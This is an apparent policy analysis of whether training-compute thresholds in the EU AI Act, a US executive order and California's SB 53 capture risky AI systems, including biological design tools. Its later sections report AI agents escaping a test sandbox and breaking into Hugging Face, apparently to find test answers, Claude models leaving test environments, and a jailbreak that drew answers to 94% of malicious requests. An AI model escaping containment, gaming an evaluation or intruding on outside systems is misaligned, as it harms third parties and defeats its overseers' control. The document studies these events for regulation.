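Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model that fails the usual test can still count as a general-purpose AI model in exceptional cases, if it displays "significant generality" and performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently. ESM3 performs several tasks, but all of them concern proteins, and the Act doesn't specify whether generality within one field is enough. One recital suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large scale by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of its own data). Even ESM3-open has that many parameters, but the next recital gives only text, audio, images and video as examples of content. Only the Court of Justice could settle the question authoritatively.

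Changing only the compute threshold or only the definition of a general-purpose model would achieve little. If the EU lowered its systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP, Evo 2 would still not be covered, because it does not generate language. If the Commission instead accepted DNA as a language, Evo 2 would become a general-purpose model, but at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP the Act would not presume systemic risk. Its developer would have only the basic duties. For a model under a fully open licence, these are a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, neither of which has much to do with pathogens. Even with the new definition, ESM3-open would probably fall short of the 10^23 FLOP used to identify general-purpose models.

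The Commission could cover a particular tool without a new law by accepting it as general-purpose and then designating it as a systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues propose doing this and revising the guidelines. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a model under Annex XIII whether or not it is general-purpose. That would be the most direct solution, but it would take much longer.

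### The biological line in Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had a compute threshold for biological design tools. In addition to its general threshold, President Biden's executive order set one at 10^23 operations for models trained using "primarily biological sequence data", with the same reporting duties. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce issued a fuller definition.

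The general threshold would have missed every model in the table. A threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, catches some of them. Because it also depends on the type of data, it can exclude ordinary language models of the same size. It was still high enough not to affect most biologists. At the chip price Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000.

When Epoch AI examined the order, it identified one model above the order's compute threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which exceeded it sixfold. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had trained xTrimoPGLM-100B on 768 A100 chips, finishing about four months before Biden signed the order. An American reporting requirement would have been hard to apply to them. In 2024, while the order was in force, ESM3-large exceeded the threshold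 about tenfold.

The word "primarily" excluded models trained on biological data mixed with a larger amount of other data. Galactica, a language model from Meta for scientific text, was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP on data that included protein databases, but most of that data was text. Epoch AI pointed out that a much larger model could be trained on every known protein sequence and still not be trained primarily on biological data. It estimated that about 7 billion sequences are publicly available. If they average 300 amino acids, with one token for each amino acid, they come to 2.1 trillion tokens. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses about ten trillion tokens, so the proteins would make up about 21% of its data.

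A better rule might count only the training operations performed on biological tokens. For that hypothetical model, the count would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, far above the biological threshold, and adding more text would not reduce it. The rule would still miss AlphaFold and ESM3-open, and it would require developers to record how much of their data was biological.

The biological threshold lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and later federal proposals do not fill the gap. The compute thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework would not cover any tool in the table. Attention in Washington has moved partly to other controls. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report in August 2026 recommended nine measures, including protecting biological tools and datasets and making weapon materials harder to obtain.

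### How dangerous the tools are

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made the broadest assessment in their 2025 Global Risk Index. They found 1,131 tools and scored 57 of the most advanced on how open to misuse, how mature and how accessible they were. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 tools were rated "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. Some of the Red tools could help predict which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape the immune system.

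Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, reports that over 60% of the 13 tools in the top category, or at least eight, were open source. Many design tools need only modest compute. The developers of the 57 tools worked in 24 countries, and most of the tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

The 13 Red-rated tools are 23% of the 57 examined. RAND Europe and its partner picked those 57 because they were advanced, so the figure does not estimate the share of all biological tools that are dangerous. This selection problem is called verification bias. A Red rating means that experts should test the tool properly, but it does not prove that anyone could cause harm with it.

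In Epoch AI's 2026 survey, only 2.3% of models had documented risk evaluations and 3.2% had any safeguards. Excluding the leading general-purpose language models, the share with safeguards falls to 1.4%. About one in five models was a fine-tuned version of an existing one, and 58 of those were based on Meta's ESM-2 family. Someone other than the original developer can therefore produce a biological tool by fine-tuning an existing model, which may take almost no compute.

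*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available studies, called many of them speculative or methodologically weak, and concluded that existing language models and biological tools did not pose an immediate risk. In the nearly two years since, according to Zakaria, researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, but the result makes the review's conclusion less reliable for newer tools.

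Part of the disagreement concerns what happens when a tool makes only some stages of an attack easier. Qureshi and colleagues divide the path from intention to release into seven stages and judge that ESM3 could plausibly help with four. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each stage. The chance of completing all seven is

0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%

If a tool raises four of those chances to 70%, the total becomes

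0.7^4 × 0.5^3 ≈ 3%

That is nearly four times as high. But if laboratory skill and materials limit one of the other stages to 1% instead of 50%, the total with the tool is 0.06%. The tool multiplies the risk by the same amount in both cases, but in the second almost every attempt still fails. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that their model combines the difficulty of getting materials, using a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step.

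These practical barriers protect better against people with little training than against people who already have the skills. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that some tools may do less to help novices than to enable worse attacks by skilled people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Candace S.Y., 2026) likewise treats the user's expertise, intent and access to a laboratory as part of the risk, along with what the AI can do.

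General-purpose AI could reduce the expertise needed to use these tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that AI agents can already choose and run several biological tools in simple tests. A regulator who assessed an agent and a tool separately by training compute would learn little about what the two could do together. The agent's developer may at least have duties under a frontier AI law. If that developer tested its agent with the main open biological tools, the tests would cover some of the danger from tools that no compute screen flags.

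### Choosing tools without counting operations

How well compute predicts the capability and risk of biological tools is an open question, according to GovAI. The Global Risk Index shows that a regulator can do the first stage of screening without it. Its assessors narrowed 1,131 tools to 57 and then to 13 by looking at what each tool does, how mature it is and who can obtain it. RAND is building an observatory that would repeat this process continuously, using software to read technical descriptions and experts to review the tools it selects. Descriptions can mislead, and the software will miss unpublished tools, but the process would pick up a small model that predicts how a virus evolves, despite its low training compute.

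The tools on the resulting list would then need capability tests. Testing methods are unsettled even for large language models, whose developers have far more money for testing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds results hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Testers of a design tool must also avoid producing anything dangerous, so they have to use safe stand-ins and then judge how far success with those would extend to the dangerous cases.

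If data limit these tools more than compute does, controlling the most sensitive data seems a more promising approach. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data. Epoch AI warns that someone with a model's parameters could restore the missing ability by fine-tuning on such sequences. Many of these sequences are already public, and the developers of 46% of the models in the survey share their training data. Controls would therefore work better for new experimental results that link sequences to dangerous properties than for existing databases. Such controls would also slow vaccine researchers who need the same results.

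NTI's *Developing guardrails for AI biodesign tools* recommends building safeguards into the tools and using managed access, in which developers vary the level of access by user. EvolutionaryScale already does something similar by keeping its larger ESM3 models on its own servers. But Qureshi and colleagues note that the open version has the same core functions, though they expect the larger models to do better on harder tasks. Managed access therefore protects most when a developer adopts it before releasing any version, and only 3.8% of the models Epoch AI surveyed were available solely through a service of that kind. Qureshi and colleagues also propose export controls that would add biological models to the EU's list of dual-use goods. This would restrict sales abroad but would not address misuse within the EU.

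Screening orders for synthetic DNA can work regardless of which tool produced the design, but only if the screeners recognise the sequence as dangerous. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers got AI-designed sequences for harmful proteins past the screening software then in use, and that the finding prompted work on better detection. Screening should hold up better if it predicts what a sequence does instead of comparing it with a list, but it has to keep improving as the design tools do. Screening also protects fully only if all suppliers take part.

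None of these measures is reliable alone, and they fail for different reasons. Leaving sequences out of a new model doesn't change earlier models, but DNA screening still applies to anyone who uses those earlier models. For this reason, Candace S.Y. argues for layers of protection, with stricter obligations for more capable tools.

### The burden on ordinary research

Biologists would bear much of the burden of strict rules. Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI, and few academic groups have lawyers or safety teams. The same tools help researchers design vaccines and medicines. If *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* is right about the present danger, strict rules would place a definite burden on research now to prevent a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated.

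Hopkins replies that the European system has tiers, so only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties, and that it exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The exemption protects academic work but weakens the rule, because a university that publishes a dangerous tool for download may qualify, even though the tool is just as dangerous as one from a company.

A short list answers the objection better than an exemption does. The 28 Red and Amber tools are about 2.5% of the 1,131 in the index, so requiring tests of those before any further release would affect almost no biologists, whereas a compute threshold low enough to include AlphaFold would cover much of the field. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which reviews Britain's options, describes an even lighter first step, in which the government assesses tools from the published literature and agrees voluntary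 guidelines with developers. This would place little burden on researchers and would show which tools need closer attention. However, a developer may publish one of those tools in the meantime, and nobody can withdraw the copies.

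## What tests and incidents below the compute lines have shown

The danger from biological design tools is still mostly a forecast. For general-purpose models, there is some direct evidence of what compute thresholds have missed, though much of it comes from the companies that built them.

### Most of a year's Claude models

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for scaling safely, said that outsiders overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models. According to IT之家, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took far less. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made the same claim that day.

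If McCandlish is right, SB 53 required no public report on most of the Claude models released in the law's first year. Anthropic publishes system cards voluntarily.

McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's most capable model of the year was below the 10^26 line. He also didn't explain which operations he had counted. A model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain and the same again for reinforcement learning would be under the line if only pretraining counts, but over it, at 1.2 × 10^26, under SB 53's broader definition. No outsider has checked the claim, and it helps Anthropic's case for a line of 10^25, but McCandlish also acknowledged that publishing the information would help competitors.

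Earlier evidence makes the claim plausible. The business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). At the chip price Heim and Koessler assumed, $30 million buys about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Epoch AI's view that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If the earlier trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP.

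Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks had argued that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of what it takes to train a leading model, which would put a leading model at about 10^27 FLOP. If both men are right, Anthropic advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute that Sacks considers typical.

The main problem seems to be that the threshold is too high. A threshold of 10^25 would cover every Claude model between the two figures. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also expects algorithms to improve faster as AI systems take over more of the research, which would make any fixed threshold go out of date sooner.

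### Gains that pretraining does not record

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss, the base model's prediction error, as a shared speed limit. In response, Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
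|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi similarly reads OpenAI's data as showing that nearly all of the company's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining hardly differed between the two models, though they were released almost three years apart. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The data have weaknesses, since models that split text into tokens differently get different losses, and OpenAI admits that it measured the losses on a small amount of text. Toby Ord suspects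 the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement.

These figures are good evidence against counting only pretraining compute, but weaker evidence against the American and European totals, which include reinforcement learning. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, so the full total may have reflected some of the change that the loss did not.

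### Government tests

Governments have tested some models below the lines. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. DeepSeek built all three on DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining compute was about a third of the European line.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. This fits the argument that new capabilities appear first in heavily trained models.

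The results on safeguards were much worse for DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American reference models answered 8%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an American model could complete 60% of an attacker's tasks and the DeepSeek model 40%. An attacker relying on that one technique would get useful help with

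0.60 × 0.08 ≈ 5%

of the tasks from the American model, and with

0.40 × 0.94 ≈ 38%

from the other. A compute count doesn't measure refusals at all. The attacker could try other techniques, though, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train its refusals away, so the difference between two open-weight models would matter less. CAISI's results also don't show that R1-0528 could help cause a catastrophe. The Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad, which is a reason to want other governments to repeat the comparison.

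The British AI Security Institute's tests illustrate a different problem. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the same year's Claude models that McCandlish was describing, succeeded almost every time on the institute's longest hacking tasks. It is a strong example of a capable model below the American line if its training took less than 10^26 FLOP, but if it took more, the line worked, and capability tests can't settle which is true without the compute figure.

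### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with the usual safety filters switched off, and the agents got out of their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

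A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said this incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. McCandlish instead said the incident fell outside regulation because the law relied on the 10^26 compute line alone.

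National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes two tests in the law, both of which an event has to pass. One defines a frontier model by its training compute, and the other defines which events involving such a model are critical.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law and AI, applied the second test in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They treated the models as frontier models without discussing the compute line. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual harm, such as an injury, so they do not apply. The fourth applies when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

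Arnold and Llerena doubt that the intrusion meets all of these conditions, and conclude that it was arguably not reportable. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions, but it isn't clear that they tried to hide this. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

Another reason, according to KQED, is that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

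The incident definition is therefore enough to explain the state's answer. The compute line could be a second reason if OpenAI's models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, but McCandlish has no way to know whether they did. He said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, which companies usually keep secret. The table shows what each change to the law would have done, assuming that a wider definition would cover any loss of control over a frontier model.

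| Version of the law | If the models took more than 10^26 FLOP | If they took between 10^25 and 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | Arguably not reportable | Not reportable |
| Line lowered to 10^25 | Arguably not reportable | Arguably not reportable |
| Wider incident definition | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Both changes | Reportable | Reportable |

Lowering the compute line without widening the definition would not clearly have required a report in either case, and a wider definition would have required one only if the models were already above the existing line.

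In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had left their test environments and got into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. If any of those models were among the majority below the 10^26 compute threshold, rewording the law's definition of an incident would not have brought their actions under it unless the threshold was also lowered.

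European law has a similar difficulty with definitions. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, only the last of these plausibly fits the intrusion.

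### California's response

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

After the intrusion, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that one task was to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the report's main proposals: state safety standards, independent testing during training as well as at release, wider incident reporting, and a power to order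 an emergency shutdown.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the reporting proposal would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, and would cut most deadlines from 15 days to two. These changes address Arnold and Llerena's objection that governments need to hear of such events before mass harm occurs. They also fit the legislature's findings in SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that timely reports help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge.

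The main proposals in the governor's announcement don't include a new compute line, which is a question for the separate yearly review of SB 53's definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, that review also covers the definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so it could change the company-size test too.

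It is less clear which developers the new standards would cover. The announcement says that "all AI companies" must follow them, while Wiblin describes standards for large frontier companies. Read literally, the announcement would cover a small firm that had fine-tuned an open-weight model, but Wiblin's description would not. A compute threshold or a size test would miss such a firm.

The report would also have companies tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and would let the state cap that share. This measure doesn't depend on how much compute went into any one model, so it could apply to a company whose strongest models are all below 10^26. But Wiblin points out that a company might relabel research as something else. These are still proposals, and an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect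 until January 2028.

OpenAI has also asked for SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security. That requirement would have applied to the July test if the models were above the compute threshold. It would not apply to a smaller model that did the same thing, because it would cover only frontier models.

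California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI without relying on the compute line. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit, filed on 16 November, alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta called the intrusion one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Bonta wants the court to impose penalties and make OpenAI change its practices, according to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. General law can therefore apply to a model of any size, but the state sued four months after the intrusion.

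### Sorting the cases

The known cases differ in why a law missed the system, or would have missed it. The last row comes from the discussion of biological tools.

| Case | Training compute | Likeliest reason for the miss | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26 FLOP | Line too high | No figures for individual models and no stated counting method |
| o1 and o3 compared with GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Capability outside a count of pretraining | A full count may have recorded part of the gain |
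| DeepSeek R1-0528 | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining | Capability outside the count, from a small reinforcement-learning stage | Its test results do not establish a catastrophic capability |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Undisclosed | Incident definition | The models may also have been below 10^26 |
| Evo 2, the genome model | About 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Legal scope, because it is not a general-purpose model | Nobody has shown that it is dangerous |

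Only the first case depends mainly on where the compute threshold is set. The intrusion is the only case that harmed an outside organisation, and also the one where the role of compute is least certain.

### How much the cases can prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that a screen can miss a certain kind of system. If McCandlish's statement is accurate, a 10^26 line can miss frontier models, even if it catches many others. The hypothetical examples in the debate over thresholds can't support a conclusion that strong.

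These cases can't show how often models below the compute thresholds are dangerous. Nobody has a list of all dangerous models, and the cases don't share a definition of danger. One concerns general capability, another concerns refusals, and another concerns an actual break-in. The sample is also heavily selected, since Anthropic had a proposal to support and CAISI chose models from a foreign competitor. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that silence from the others did not mean they had none.

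Selective disclosure can distort the comparison between large and small models. Suppose developers disclose a tenth of the incidents that involve models above a compute line but only a hundredth of those that involve models below it. If the public hears of ten incidents above the line and one below, there were actually 100 of each. Someone counting news reports would conclude that ten of every eleven incidents involve models above the line, when only half do.

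Official incident reports won't correct this verification bias if they are required only above the same compute threshold. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. But the law requires incident reports only about frontier models, so an incident with a model trained on fewer than 10^26 operations need never enter the state's records.
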